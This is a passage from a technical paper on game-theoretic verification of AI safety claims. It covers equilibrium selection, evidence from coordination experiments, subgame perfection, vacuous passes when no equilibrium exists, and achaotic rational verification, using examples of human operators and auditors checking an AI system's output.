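The number that supports a safety claim about a deployed policy $x$ is therefore $\min_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y)$, the lowest payoff over all best responses to $x$. If it is much lower than the optimistic value, the developer can try a nearby policy that breaks the tie, and the verifier can then evaluate that policy.

### Using the existential check to find failures

Running the existential check on the negated property is a sound way to find failures. In OPERATORS, this means searching for an equilibrium in which neither operator checks. The search finds one, which refutes the claim that every equilibrium is safe.

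An incomplete search for an unsafe equilibrium is still useful. The verifier can limit people to simple strategies, try likely patterns first or stop after an hour. An unsafe equilibrium found this way is still an equilibrium of the model, provided the verifier confirms that no player gains by deviating, even to a more complex strategy. If the model describes the AI system's policy only loosely, the equilibrium may be a false alarm, so the verifier should compare it with the real system's behaviour and refine the description if they differ.

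Existing algorithms can do this search by finding an equilibrium with given payoffs. The verifier fixes the AI system's policy and adds an observer who has no moves and wins if the hazard occurs. Because the observer cannot deviate, any equilibrium in which it wins is an unsafe equilibrium among the people. Condurache and colleagues report that finding an equilibrium with payoffs between given bounds is in NP when every player wants to reach some set of states. The observer's goal has this form when the property is that a hazard never occurs, so the method applies directly if the people's goals do too.

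## What makes people settle on one equilibrium rather than another

Passing the existential check supports a safety claim about one round of OPERATORS only if there is reason to expect "both check" rather than "neither checks". Game theorists have looked for such reasons in the payoffs, past play, the labels attached to the choices and advice from a third party.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

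John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection (1988) compares equilibria by two criteria. The first is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In OPERATORS, "both check" payoff-dominates "neither checks" by 4 to 3.

Risk dominance takes account of how costly it is to be wrong about the other player. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what that player would lose by switching alone. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two deviation losses is larger, a definition that Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, also use. For OPERATORS the products are

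$$\text{both check: } (4-3)(4-3) = 1, \qquad \text{neither checks: } (3-0)(3-0) = 9.$$

"Neither checks" is therefore risk-dominant. Because the game is symmetric, a simpler calculation gives the same answer. If an operator treats the other's two actions as equally likely, checking is worth $(4+0)/2 = 2$ and not checking is worth 3.

An operator benefits from checking only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will check too, so it takes much less doubt to upset the safe equilibrium than the unsafe one.

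So the unsafe equilibrium is risk-dominant and the safe one is payoff-dominant. Crawford (1991) points out in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that Harsanyi and Selten give payoff dominance first priority. Their full theory therefore predicts that both operators check, whereas risk dominance alone predicts that neither does. A verifier could cite the full theory to support the safe equilibrium, but experiments with similar games give reason for caution.

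### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had undergraduates choose an effort level from 1 to 7, all at the same time and without talking. In each round, subject $i$ earned, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20\,\min(e_1,\dots,e_n) - 0.10\,e_i.$$

The lowest effort in the group sets the output, so any effort above that level is wasted. If all subjects choose the same level, none gains by changing alone, so each of the seven levels is a pure-strategy equilibrium. Everyone earns 1.30 if all choose 7 and 0.70 if all choose 1. After each round the subjects learned only the group's minimum.

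According to Crawford's summary of the results, groups of 14 to 16 people began with widely scattered choices and then lowered their effort, with 72% of subjects reaching effort 1 within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose effort 7 immediately and 96% reached it by the fifth round, so confusion about the payoffs probably did not cause the earlier decline. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of subjects reached effort 1 within five rounds, although nearly everyone had just been choosing 7.

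Some of the same subjects later played in pairs with the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of subjects reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

The best equilibrium pays 1.30 in both groups and pairs, so payoff dominance can't explain the difference between them, but choosing 7 is riskier in a group. Let $p$ be the probability that everyone else chooses 7, and suppose that otherwise somebody chooses 1. Choosing 7 is then worth $1.30p + 0.10(1-p)$, which is more than the certain 0.70 from choosing 1 only if $p > 1/2$. In a pair, the partner only has to be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must choose 7 with a probability of more than 0.95, since $0.95^{14}$ is about 0.49.

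For pairs, neither extreme is risk-dominant, which fits the way choices drifted in no clear direction when partners changed. Crawford suggests that subjects in most treatments used past rounds mainly to predict others' choices, but that those in fixed pairs may also have tried to influence their partner. A person with a fixed partner can choose 7, lose money for a round or two and hope that the partner follows. Two operators who share every shift can do the same, but operators assigned from a large rota have less to gain from it.

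OPERATORS involves only two people, but each needs to be 75% sure of the other, compared with 50% in these pairs. A closer match is a game by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross that Devetag and Ortmann describe. The risky action pays 1,000 if both players choose it and 0 if only one does, while the safe action always pays 800, so a player needs to be 80% sure of the other before taking the risk. Subjects played with changing partners and, without communication, commonly failed to reach the better equilibrium. Failures were still frequent when one player could send a message beforehand, but disappeared when both could. Whether the two operators can talk before they decide may therefore matter more than anything in the payoff table. A model that leaves out messages has the same equilibria whether or not the operators can talk.

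### How general the failures are

Other researchers replicated the slide to the bottom in groups of 6 to 14 people. But Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They cite experiments in which people coordinated better when the best equilibrium paid more, when effort cost less, or when they could change their effort in smaller steps over more rounds. In another experiment, longer play helped but did not bring every group to the best outcome.

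Their survey weakens any general claim that people end up in the worst equilibrium. It is less useful to a verifier judging a single workplace, which may lack the aids that made coordination succeed. A large team closely resembles the groups that failed if its members can't see each other's work and one omission spoils everyone's effort.

The cost of effort can affect which equilibrium people reach without changing the result of either check. In the minimum-effort game, every profile in which all players choose the same level is an equilibrium for any cost per unit strictly between 0 and 0.20. The existential and universal checks depend only on which equilibria exist, so they give the same answers at a cost of 0.01 as at 0.19. Yet Goeree and Holt, who varied the cost in games with two or three players, found that subjects reached the best equilibrium significantly more often when the cost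 was lower.

### Past play and conventions

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game in which pay depended on the group's median effort and on how far each subject was from it. Groups of nine almost always settled within ten rounds on the equilibrium that matched their first median, so groups that started higher stayed higher. In the large minimum-effort groups, by contrast, the starting point didn't affect the final outcome. Devetag and Ortmann warn that the penalties for deviating also differed between the two games, so the switch from minimum to median may not fully explain the different results.

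Crawford explains such patterns with a model in which people repeatedly meet at random and the action with the higher current payoff becomes more common. In OPERATORS, the 75% threshold then applies to the share $s$ of a large workforce that checks. Checking spreads to everyone if $s$ is above 3/4 and dies out if it is below. A workplace in which 70% of operators check in the first week would therefore end up with no one checking, even though most operators started with the safe action.

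A verifier with access to the workplace can measure the share $s$ over time. A high and stable share is good evidence for the safe equilibrium. A single early measurement is weaker evidence, because many people in the minimum-effort groups also began above the lowest effort level. The threshold of 3/4 applies only when operators meet in random pairs. If one person's failure to check spoils everyone's effort at once, Crawford's model implies that one person stopping can lead others to stop too.

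Some equilibria also require people to know which role is theirs. Crawford compares two traffic games. Drivers who meet head-on need to choose the same side of the road, and a population can settle on the left or the right. When drivers meet at an intersection, one must go while the other stops. If nothing distinguishes them, the only stable pattern in his model is that half the drivers go and half stop, so in half of all meetings both drivers go or both stop. A traffic light solves this because one driver sees green when the other sees red.

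The intersection problem would arise in a version of OPERATORS where one check per output is enough. The model then has an equilibrium in which operator 1 checks and operator 2 doesn't, but "operator 1" is a label in the model. Two people who open the same output on separate screens can play this equilibrium only if they can tell which of them is operator 1, for example from a name on the task. A verifier who finds a safe equilibrium in which operators have different roles should confirm that the real interface supplies such a label.

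### Focal points

Labels can also help when everybody has to do the same thing. Thomas Schelling proposed that a detail with no effect on payoffs can draw people to one equilibrium because each expects the others to notice it too. Such an equilibrium is called a focal point. In OPERATORS, a form with two signature boxes might lead both operators to think that both should check, even if nobody enforces the signatures.

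Experiments on focal points often use tacit bargaining games, in which players must agree without communicating and may prefer different agreements. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, earlier tests found that conflicts of interest make people less likely to rely on focal points. In its own experiment, subjects couldn't see the other player's payoffs. They still considered their own, although these couldn't help them coordinate. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, separated inequality from conflict of interest and found that subjects could still use labels to coordinate when their payoffs were unequal.

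The operators in OPERATORS agree on which equilibrium is better, which favours a focal point. The two signature boxes still have to make each operator more than 75% confident that the other will check. A verifier can't tell from the form how confident the operators will be, but could estimate it in a trial with real operators.

### Telling people which equilibrium to play

An employer can also tell players which equilibrium to play, and cooperative synthesis relies on this step. In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) had an arbiter publicly assign an equilibrium to pairs of players. Subjects resisted an assigned equilibrium when another one paid both of them more, or when the assignment treated players in identical positions differently.

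A follow-up, *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, used a game with the same conflict as OPERATORS, where one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other risk-dominant. Without an assignment, most subjects failed to reach the better equilibrium. With one, most subjects always reached it, and it made no difference whether the assignment was common knowledge or almost common knowledge. This is encouraging for an employer who tells both operators to check, but failures among the remaining subjects may be too many to support a safety claim.

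Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, measured how often people follow advice when their interests partly conflict. Their 192 subjects played a version of Chicken, in which each player either stands firm or yields. If both stand firm, they get nothing. If both yield, each gets 7. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. Each subject played 40 rounds with changing opponents and received a private recommendation in 20 of them. Everyone knew the probabilities the computer used to draw the recommendations, and that following them was optional.

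The treatments differed in these probabilities. In three of them, following the advice was a best response for anyone who expected the other player to follow it too. In the fourth, labelled "very good", a player told to yield would have done better to stand firm.

| Treatment | Recommended outcomes | Average payoff if both follow | Recommendations followed | Pairs in which both followed | Pairs expected if players ignored advice |
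|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | one firm, one yields (always) | 6.0 | 67.2% | 45.4% | 24.0% |
| Good | one firm, one yields (2/3); both yield (1/3) | 6.3 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 27.7% |
| Bad | one firm, one yields (4/5); both firm (1/5) | 4.8 | 54.1% | 26.9% | 22.6% |
| Very good | one firm, one yields (1/5); both yield (4/5) | 6.8 | 59.9% | 38.1% | 33.6% |

The last column assumes that players use the game's mixed equilibrium, which pays each of them 5.4. The "Nash" treatment is the most relevant to a verifier because it always recommended one of the two pure equilibria. Individuals followed about two thirds of these recommendations, but both members of a pair did so in fewer than half the cases. In the last five rounds, the figure for pairs rose only to 51.7%. Reporting only individual compliance would make the recommended equilibrium look much more likely than it was.

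Subjects mostly ignored the "bad" advice, which would have paid them less than the mixed equilibrium, even though following it was also an equilibrium. Operators might also resist a safe procedure that leaves them worse off than their current habits do. The experiment had only four sessions per treatment, so the statistical tests are weak. An employer's instruction also carries more authority than the optional on-screen hints the subjects saw.

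Cason and Sharma used a similar game in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria* (2007), and their subjects followed about 80% of recommendations in the baseline treatment. To find out why people rejected the rest, they replaced one player with a robot that always followed its recommendation. Subjects then followed their own recommendations, including when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects had rejected recommendations because they were unsure what the other player would do, not because they cared how much the other player earned. People should also doubt a partner less when it is an AI system with a fixed policy, provided they know the policy well enough to rely on it.

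A recommendation also leaves the unsafe equilibria in place. Duffy and Feltovich note that a game with recommendations always has equilibria in which everybody ignores them. The universal check on one-round OPERATORS therefore still fails after the employer's announcement, even if the announcement makes the operators much more likely to check.

If two operators have talked to each other or received a clear instruction, the evidence makes it a reasonable working assumption that they will settle on the safe equilibrium, though this still needs to be confirmed by observation. The evidence does not support the same assumption for a large team whose members choose without contact.

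### Ruling out equilibria that rest on empty threats

A verifier who can't predict which equilibrium people will reach may still exclude some of them. A refinement is a stricter definition of equilibrium that removes implausible cases, on the theory that people won't play them. Subgame perfection, the refinement that matters most for games played over time, requires a strategy profile to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the profile would never produce.

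The small game from Brice and colleagues works as a workplace example if both players are people. An operator who has noticed a fault can stay silent or report it to a manager, who can repair it or close the project. Both get 1 if the manager repairs the fault and 0 otherwise. The property to check is that somebody repairs the fault.

The Nash equilibrium in which the operator stays silent relies on the manager's threat to close the project after a report. The manager never has to carry out the threat, since no report ever comes, and fixing the AI system's policy doesn't remove it, because it comes from a person. But if the operator did report the fault, closing the project would give the manager 0 instead of 1, so the threat isn't credible and the equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the operator eventually reports the fault and the manager repairs it.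 The property therefore passes the universal check over subgame-perfect equilibria, even though it fails over Nash equilibria.

A verifier who drops the silent equilibrium assumes that the manager would act on the modelled payoffs even after an unwelcome surprise, and that the operator is confident of this. Both assumptions can be wrong. A manager might close the project out of anger, or to discourage later reports. If the manager benefits from discouraging reports, the modelled payoffs are wrong and the threat may be credible. The operator might stay silent because of a rumour about what happened to the last person who spoke up. In each case, the filtered check passes a workplace where the fault goes unreported.

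Keeping all Nash equilibria avoids this mistake but produces false alarms. If the manager would certainly repair the fault and everyone knows it, the check fails because of an outcome that won't happen, and the developer may redesign a reporting procedure that already works. Such false alarms are likely because the search supports its counterexamples with the harshest punishments available, no matter how much they hurt the people who carry them out. The resulting profile can contain empty threats even when milder, credible responses would sustain the same run.

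It therefore makes sense to check the property in all Nash equilibria first. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a property that holds in every Nash equilibrium also holds in every subgame-perfect one. If the property fails, the verifier can test whether the counterexample is subgame-perfect. Brice and colleagues do this with a deviation game, which compares a run that follows the profile with one in which a single player may depart from it. To test subgame perfection, the comparison can start from any history, including one that the profile would never produce. The profile fails the test if the player gets more by departing in any of these comparisons.

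This test takes polynomial time for parity, mean-payoff and discounted-sum games, and for games in which players race to a target. A counterexample that fails it may still have a credible version, so the verifier has to repeat the universal check over subgame-perfect equilibria before dismissing the reported violation. For parity games, this check is coNP-complete, as it is for Nash equilibria. For races to a target, it is PSPACE-complete, compared with coNP-complete for Nash equilibria.

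In repeated OPERATORS with long-run averages, subgame perfection does not rule out any equilibrium run. Suppose that after any departure both operators stop checking forever. This punishment is credible because neither operator gains by checking alone. It holds each operator to an average of 3, and every equilibrium run gives both operators at least 3, so this punishment sustains all of them, including the run in which one operator checks alone in a quarter of all rounds.

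Other standard refinements, which test whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes by the players, don't separate the two pure equilibria of one-round OPERATORS either. Both are strict, meaning each operator would lose by switching alone, so a small enough chance of error doesn't change which action is best. Crawford makes the same point about the minimum-effort game, where all seven equilibria survive such refinements but large groups moved towards only one of them.

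## Passing the universal check because no equilibrium exists

Refinements such as subgame perfection shrink the set of equilibria that a universal check must cover, sometimes leaving none. Some games have no Nash equilibrium to begin with. Any claim about every member of an empty set is vacuously true, so if $NE(M) = \emptyset$, the universal check passes for $\varphi$, for $\neg\varphi$ and even for the formula "false", which no run satisfies.

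The EVE tool reports a pass when it finds no equilibrium that violates $\varphi$. In their paper on EVE, Gutierrez and colleagues point out that this happens when every equilibrium satisfies $\varphi$, but also when there are no equilibria, in which case they call the result "vacuously true". A user who sees only the pass can't tell which case occurred.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. In each of the four pure-strategy profiles, the loser would have won by turning over their own coin, so none of the four is an equilibrium.

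An audit can have the same structure. Suppose an operator skips checking one of two batches of the AI system's output, and an auditor has time to inspect only one batch. The auditor gets 1 for finding the unchecked batch and 0 for missing it, and the operator's payoffs are the reverse. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so "the auditor finds the unchecked batch" and "the auditor misses the unchecked batch" both pass the universal check. A developer who tested only the first property would get a formally correct pass that gives no information about the audit.

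Repeating OPERATORS created many new equilibria, but repeating the audit creates none if strategies are deterministic. A player who knows the other's deterministic strategy can predict every move and win every round. Each player could get a long-run average of 1 by deviating, so an equilibrium would have to give both an average of at least 1. But only one player wins each round, so their averages add up to at most 1.

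Abate and colleagues call a system without equilibria "inherently unstable", because whatever the players do, at least one of them would have preferred to do something else. The operator and the auditor will still act, but the model doesn't predict how.

### An equivalence that fails with simultaneous moves

Matching pennies also appears to be a counterexample to a step in a proof sketched in Abate and colleagues' survey. The proof is meant to show that the universal check is at least as hard as LTL synthesis, and it uses a game in which player $E$ has the goal $\varphi$ and player $A$ has the goal $\neg\varphi$. According to the published version, $E$ has a winning strategy for $\varphi$ if and only if $\varphi$ holds on all Nash equilibrium runs. The survey's setting is iterated Boolean games, in which both players move simultaneously and use deterministic strategies.

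Let $E$ control the variable $p$, let $A$ control $q$, and let $\varphi$ be $p \leftrightarrow q$. An LTL formula without time operators refers to the first round, so this is matching pennies. The game has no equilibrium, so $\varphi$ holds vacuously on all equilibrium runs. Yet $E$ has no winning strategy, because whatever first move $E$ makes, $A$ can make $q$ differ from $p$.

Half of the equivalence is correct. If $E$ can force $\varphi$, then $E$ would deviate from any profile that violates it, so $\varphi$ holds in every equilibrium. But an equilibrium that violates $\varphi$ exists exactly when $A$ can force $\neg\varphi$, so a universal pass for $\varphi$ shows only that $A$ cannot force $\neg\varphi$, which is less than the survey claims. If the players took turns and saw each other's moves, one of them could always force their goal, so $A$ being unable to force $\neg\varphi$ would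 be equivalent to $E$ being able to force $\varphi$. When they move simultaneously, there may be no player who can force their goal.

The complexity result still holds. The existential check for $\varphi$ solves LTL synthesis in this game, so by duality the universal check for $\neg\varphi$ does too, with the answer reversed.

The mistake would be more serious in a safety case. A verifier might model a defender and an attacker with opposite goals and treat passing the universal check as proof that the defender can guarantee safety. If the two players move simultaneously, passing proves only that the attacker has no deterministic strategy that is certain to succeed.

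### When an equilibrium is certain to exist

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In the audit, each person chooses each batch with probability 1/2, because the other could exploit any known preference. The auditor then finds the skipped check half the time, so neither "the auditor is certain to find it" nor "the auditor is certain to miss it" holds. Both claims therefore fail the universal check, which they passed vacuously when there was no equilibrium.

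With $n$ batches there is still no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the only mixed equilibrium, both people choose uniformly at random, and the auditor succeeds with probability $1/n$. With 100 batches, the universal check in pure strategies still passes the claim "the auditor finds the skipped check", although in the mixed equilibrium the auditor finds it one time in a hundred.

Nash's theorem doesn't cover games that go on forever, because each player then has infinitely many strategies. In such games even a single player may have no best response. Suppose an operator who notices a fault gets $1 - 1/n$ for reporting it in round $n$ and 0 for never reporting it. Whenever the operator reports, they would have got more by waiting one more round. The operator therefore has no best response to the AI system's policy, so there is no AI-fixed equilibrium, and "the operator eventually reports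 the fault" and "the operator never reports the fault" both pass the universal check.

Holding the AI system's policy fixed can also ensure that an equilibrium exists. Suppose the auditor is an AI system whose deployed policy is always to inspect the first batch. The operator's best response is to skip the check on the second batch, and the policy and this response together form an AI-fixed equilibrium. The claim that the auditor finds the skipped check now fails, as it should. An AI-fixed equilibrium always exists when the only other player is one person with finitely many strategies, because that person has a best response to any fixed policy.

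Taking turns also helps ensure that an equilibrium exists. Brice and colleagues consider five classes of turn-based games: parity, races to a target, energy, discounted-sum and mean-payoff. People always have a Nash response to the system's policy in all five classes, and a subgame-perfect response in all but mean-payoff games.

Mean-payoff games always have a Nash equilibrium. When each player follows a strategy that would be optimal if everyone else were hostile, the resulting run pays each player at least as much as they could force from any point along it. The threat of punishment is therefore enough to sustain the run as an equilibrium.

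This argument works only if the highest payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to. The two are equal in turn-based mean-payoff games. In matching pennies with pure strategies, a player can't guarantee more than 0, but the opponent can't hold them below 1, because the player has a winning reply to any fixed choice of heads or tails.

Whether an equilibrium exists can also depend on the verification tool. Gutierrez and colleagues compare EVE with PRALINE and MCMAS, which model strategies differently. MCMAS, for example, allows only memoryless strategies when it searches for equilibria. Given two models with the same step-by-step behaviour, PRALINE and MCMAS may find an equilibrium in one and none in the other, whereas EVE gives the same answer for both. Models are often simplified before the check to save computing time. Under the strategy models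 of PRALINE and MCMAS, this could turn a real failure into a vacuous pass.

### The temptation of chaos

In mean-payoff games, a verifier can get a vacuous pass by switching from Nash equilibria to subgame-perfect ones. Brice and colleagues give an example in which Leader, the component under test, makes no moves and gets 0 on every run. The claim that Leader gets more than 1 is false on every run, but it passes the universal check over subgame-perfect equilibria because the game has none. Brice and colleagues call this the temptation of chaos. A developer who searched for policies that pass such a check could end up with one that passes only because people have no rational way to respond to it.

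A small workplace game shows how this can happen. An operator and a supervisor handle a fault ticket, and each cares about their own long-run average payoff. The operator, who has the ticket first, can apply a quick fix, after which both get 1 per round forever, or pass the ticket to the supervisor. He can repair the fault properly, after which both get 2 per round forever, or hand the ticket back. While the ticket goes back and forth, the operator gets 0 per round and the supervisor gets 3, perhaps because he bills for the time. The AI system's policy is fixed, and its developer gets 0 whatever the operator and supervisor do.

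Suppose this game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

1. The ticket can't go back and forth forever after any history, because the operator would get 0 and could get 1 with a quick fix.
2. Whenever the supervisor holds the ticket, the outcome must be a proper repair. He can get 2 by repairing the fault himself, and the only other possible outcome, a quick fix, gives him 1.
3. The operator therefore gets 2 by passing the ticket on, so she never applies the quick fix.
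4. But if she never applies it, the supervisor can get 3 by handing the ticket back every time, which is more than the 2 he gets from a repair.

The last step contradicts the assumption, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

The game does have Nash equilibria. In one, the operator passes the ticket to the supervisor, who repairs the fault, and both get 2. The operator threatens to apply the quick fix, leaving the supervisor with 1, if he hands the ticket back. The threat isn't credible, because if he did hand it back, she would do better to pass it on again.

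Suppose a verifier checks the claim that the developer gets more than 1. The claim fails over Nash equilibria, and this equilibrium could be the counterexample. The verifier notices the empty threat and repeats the check over subgame-perfect equilibria, which is the right way to find out whether any equilibrium without empty threats also violates the claim. The second check passes because there are no subgame-perfect equilibria. Unless the verifier also tests whether one exists, it would dismiss a violation that occurs on every run.

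### Achaotic rational verification

Brice and colleagues' remedy is to test the claim against responses that are as rational as the game permits. They call this achaotic rational verification. Let $R_\varepsilon(\sigma_L)$ be the set of responses to Leader's policy $\sigma_L$ in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. In the subgame-perfect version, this must hold after every history compatible with the policy. The policy passes with threshold $t$ if

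$$\exists \varepsilon \ge 0:\quad R_\varepsilon(\sigma_L) \neq \emptyset \;\wedge\; \forall \sigma \in R_\varepsilon(\sigma_L):\ u_L(\rho(\sigma_L,\sigma)) > t.$$

The first condition rules out a vacuous pass. Raising $\varepsilon$ can only add responses, so the check is easiest to pass at the smallest tolerance that allows any response. Brice and colleagues prove that mean-payoff games always have such a smallest tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\min}$. If an exact equilibrium exists, $\varepsilon_{\min} = 0$ and the result is the same as for the ordinary universal check.

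In their example, $\varepsilon_{\min} = 1$. Leader gets 0 against every response at that tolerance, so the claim that Leader gets more than 1 now fails.

The ticket game also has $\varepsilon_{\min} = 1$. Each of the four steps relies on somebody gaining at least 1, so the contradiction remains at any smaller tolerance. At a tolerance of exactly 1, there is an equilibrium in which the operator plans to always apply the quick fix and the supervisor plans to always repair. She could gain 1 by passing the ticket on, which the tolerance allows, and he could gain nothing by changing his plan.

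The same tolerance also allows the ticket to go back and forth forever, since the operator could gain only 1 by ending it. The property "somebody eventually deals with the fault" therefore fails too, although it passed vacuously in the ordinary subgame-perfect check. In this game the remedy rules out none of the three outcomes, so for properties of the outcome it gives the same answer as ordinary model checking. That is better than a vacuous pass, but assuming that people are rational has not narrowed the possible outcomes. The tolerance of 1 follows entirely from the payoffs, so it doesn't measure how careful the operator and supervisor are.

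The definition also works for the operator whose payoff for reporting a fault rises each round, although that game has no smallest tolerance at which responses exist. Reporting in round $n$ leaves less than $1/n$ to gain, so responses exist at every $\varepsilon > 0$. Never reporting gives up almost 1, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the operator eventually reports the fault in every permitted response, though never before round 10. The claim "the operator eventually reports the fault" passes, but "the operator reports it within 1,000 rounds" fails at every tolerance because waiting longer is always permitted.

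### What the remedy costs

For subgame-perfect responses in mean-payoff games, Brice and colleagues prove that the achaotic check is $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete. The ordinary check is coNP-complete. $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can get immediate answers to questions in NP.

The algorithm finds $\varepsilon_{\min}$ by binary search. Deciding whether a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is in NP, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is at most twice the largest absolute reward. In the ticket game the largest reward is 3, so the search starts between 0 and 6. An equilibrium exists at 3 and at 1.5 but not at 0.75, and the interval narrows towards 1. Brice and colleagues also prove that $\varepsilon_{\min}$ can be written in a polynomial number of bits, so the search can stop at the exact value after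 polynomially many existence checks. The algorithm then checks whether some response at that tolerance gives Leader $t$ or less.

Their hardness proof shows why computing the tolerance takes extra work. They build games in which the binary digits of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ encode the first assignment, in dictionary order, that satisfies a given logical formula. Computing the tolerance then requires finding that assignment, not just deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists.

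Brice's thesis still requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible, and gives the same complexity for mean-payoff games.

The achaotic check can still miss a vacuous pass when the verifier describes the AI system's policy by a loose table that covers several policies. In the 2023 paper by Brice and colleagues, the check requires responses to exist for at least one policy in the set, while the threshold must hold for all of them. At the chosen tolerance, people may have a response to another policy in the set but none to the deployed one, so the pass is vacuous for the deployed system. Non-Emptiness has the same problem in the product game, because an equilibrium there may belong to a policy that nobody deployed. A test for existence therefore needs an exact description of the deployed policy, even if the universal check can use a loose one.

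### Running Non-Emptiness beside every universal check

The simplest protection is to run Non-Emptiness with every universal check, on the same model and with the same kind of equilibrium and strategies. A verifier who runs both the existential and universal checks on the same property already knows whether an equilibrium exists. In a model without chance, the two checks have four possible combinations of results.

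| Existential check | Universal check | Equilibria in the model |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | at least one exists, and all satisfy the property |
| passes | fails | some satisfy the property and some violate it |
| fails | fails | at least one exists, and all violate the property |
| fails | passes | none exists |

The last row also holds in games with chance when both checks test whether the property holds almost surely. If at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium satisfies the property, the existential check passes.

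The extra test is feasible whenever the universal check is. For iterated Boolean games, Abate and colleagues report that Non-Emptiness has the same complexity as the other two checks. In the five turn-based classes, the test is needed only for subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games, where it is a single decision problem in NP. The verifier needs the more demanding search for $\varepsilon_{\min}$ only if no equilibrium exists.

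The verifier has to test again whether an equilibrium exists each time it narrows the set of equilibria. Limiting memory, banning mixed strategies, requiring subgame perfection or excluding equilibria that seem implausible can remove the last remaining equilibrium. If the test times out, the universal pass may be vacuous, and the verifier shouldn't rely on it.

If no equilibrium exists, passing the universal check is not evidence that the system is safe or unsafe. The verifier can instead allow mixed strategies, check Nash equilibria rather than subgame-perfect ones, or use the smallest tolerance at which an approximate equilibrium exists. The verifier can also use ordinary model checking, and if the property holds on every run, the safety claim doesn't depend on an equilibrium.

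## Why a property that holds in every equilibrium can still fail without coordination

Suppose equilibria exist, so the check isn't vacuous, and the property holds in all of them. Passing the check still guarantees the property only for strategy profiles that are equilibria, and each person chooses only their own strategy. If two people expect different equilibria and each plays their part in the one they expect, the resulting profile may not be an equilibrium, and then the property may not hold.

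The game DRIVERS is the simplest example. Two drivers meet head-on on an unmarked road, and each keeps to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and get 1 each. Otherwise they crash and get 0. The pure equilibria are "both left" and "both right", so "no crash" passes the universal check in pure strategies. But if one driver keeps left because people do so at home, and the other keeps right for the same reason, they crash, even though each driver's strategy is part of an equilibrium with no crash.

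The same failure can occur in one-round OPERATORS. "Nobody checks alone" holds in both pure equilibria, but if operator 1 expects "both check" and operator 2 expects "neither checks", operator 1 checks alone.

The problem grows with the number of people. Suppose five colleagues each pick one of three radio channels and get one point for every colleague on the same channel. The only pure equilibria are the three in which all five share a channel, so "everyone is on the same channel" passes the universal check. But there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations of choices, so colleagues who picked at random would all end up on the same channel with probability $3/243 = 1/81$.

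Let $E_i$ be the set of strategies that player $i$ uses in at least one equilibrium. If each player chooses an equilibrium strategy without coordinating, together they can produce any profile in $E_1 \times \dots \times E_n$. The universal check covers only the profiles in $NE(M)$, which may be a much smaller set.

### Mixed strategies reveal some of the failures

DRIVERS has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If driver 2 keeps left with probability $q$, driver 1 gets $q$ on average from keeping left and $1-q$ from keeping right. Driver 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so $q = 1/2$. By symmetry, driver 1 also keeps left with probability $1/2$. The drivers then crash with probability $2 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac12$. "No crash" therefore passes the universal check if the verifier considers only pure strategies, and fails it if mixed strategies count too.

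Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gives an example with the same structure, in which matching choices pay 1 and mismatched choices pay $-10$. The equilibria are the same, so in the mixed one the players still mismatch half the time, even though a mismatch is much worse. The verdict on OPERATORS changes in the same way. In its mixed equilibrium, each operator checks with probability 3/4, so exactly one of them checks with probability $2 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac14 = \frac38$.

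EVE checks only deterministic strategies, so it would report a pass for DRIVERS. Two strangers who expect different conventions can still crash, even if neither randomises. A verifier could defend leaving out the mixed equilibrium because it is fragile. If slightly more than half of all drivers keep right, keeping right becomes better for everyone and the population moves away from the even split, which is a fair reason to doubt that drivers will go on crashing half the time.

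Even a check that includes mixed strategies can miss the problem. Suppose driver 1 chooses first and driver 2 can see the choice. Driver 2 can always avoid a crash by copying driver 1, so there is no crash in any equilibrium, pure or mixed. But "keep right without looking" is also an equilibrium strategy for driver 2, because it is a best response if driver 1 keeps right. If driver 2 uses it while driver 1 keeps left, as in the left-hand equilibrium, they crash. Driver 2 doesn't look because looking makes no difference in the equilibrium driver 2 expects. An operator takes the same kind of risk by approving whatever a colleague has signed because the colleague has always been careful.

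### When the gap closes

Nash calls the equilibria of a game interchangeable if replacing a player's strategy in one equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. Then $NE(M) = E_1 \times \dots \times E_n$, and a universal pass also covers players who choose their strategies from different equilibria. Nash calls such games solvable, and lists the example with payoffs of 1 and $-10$ as unsolvable.

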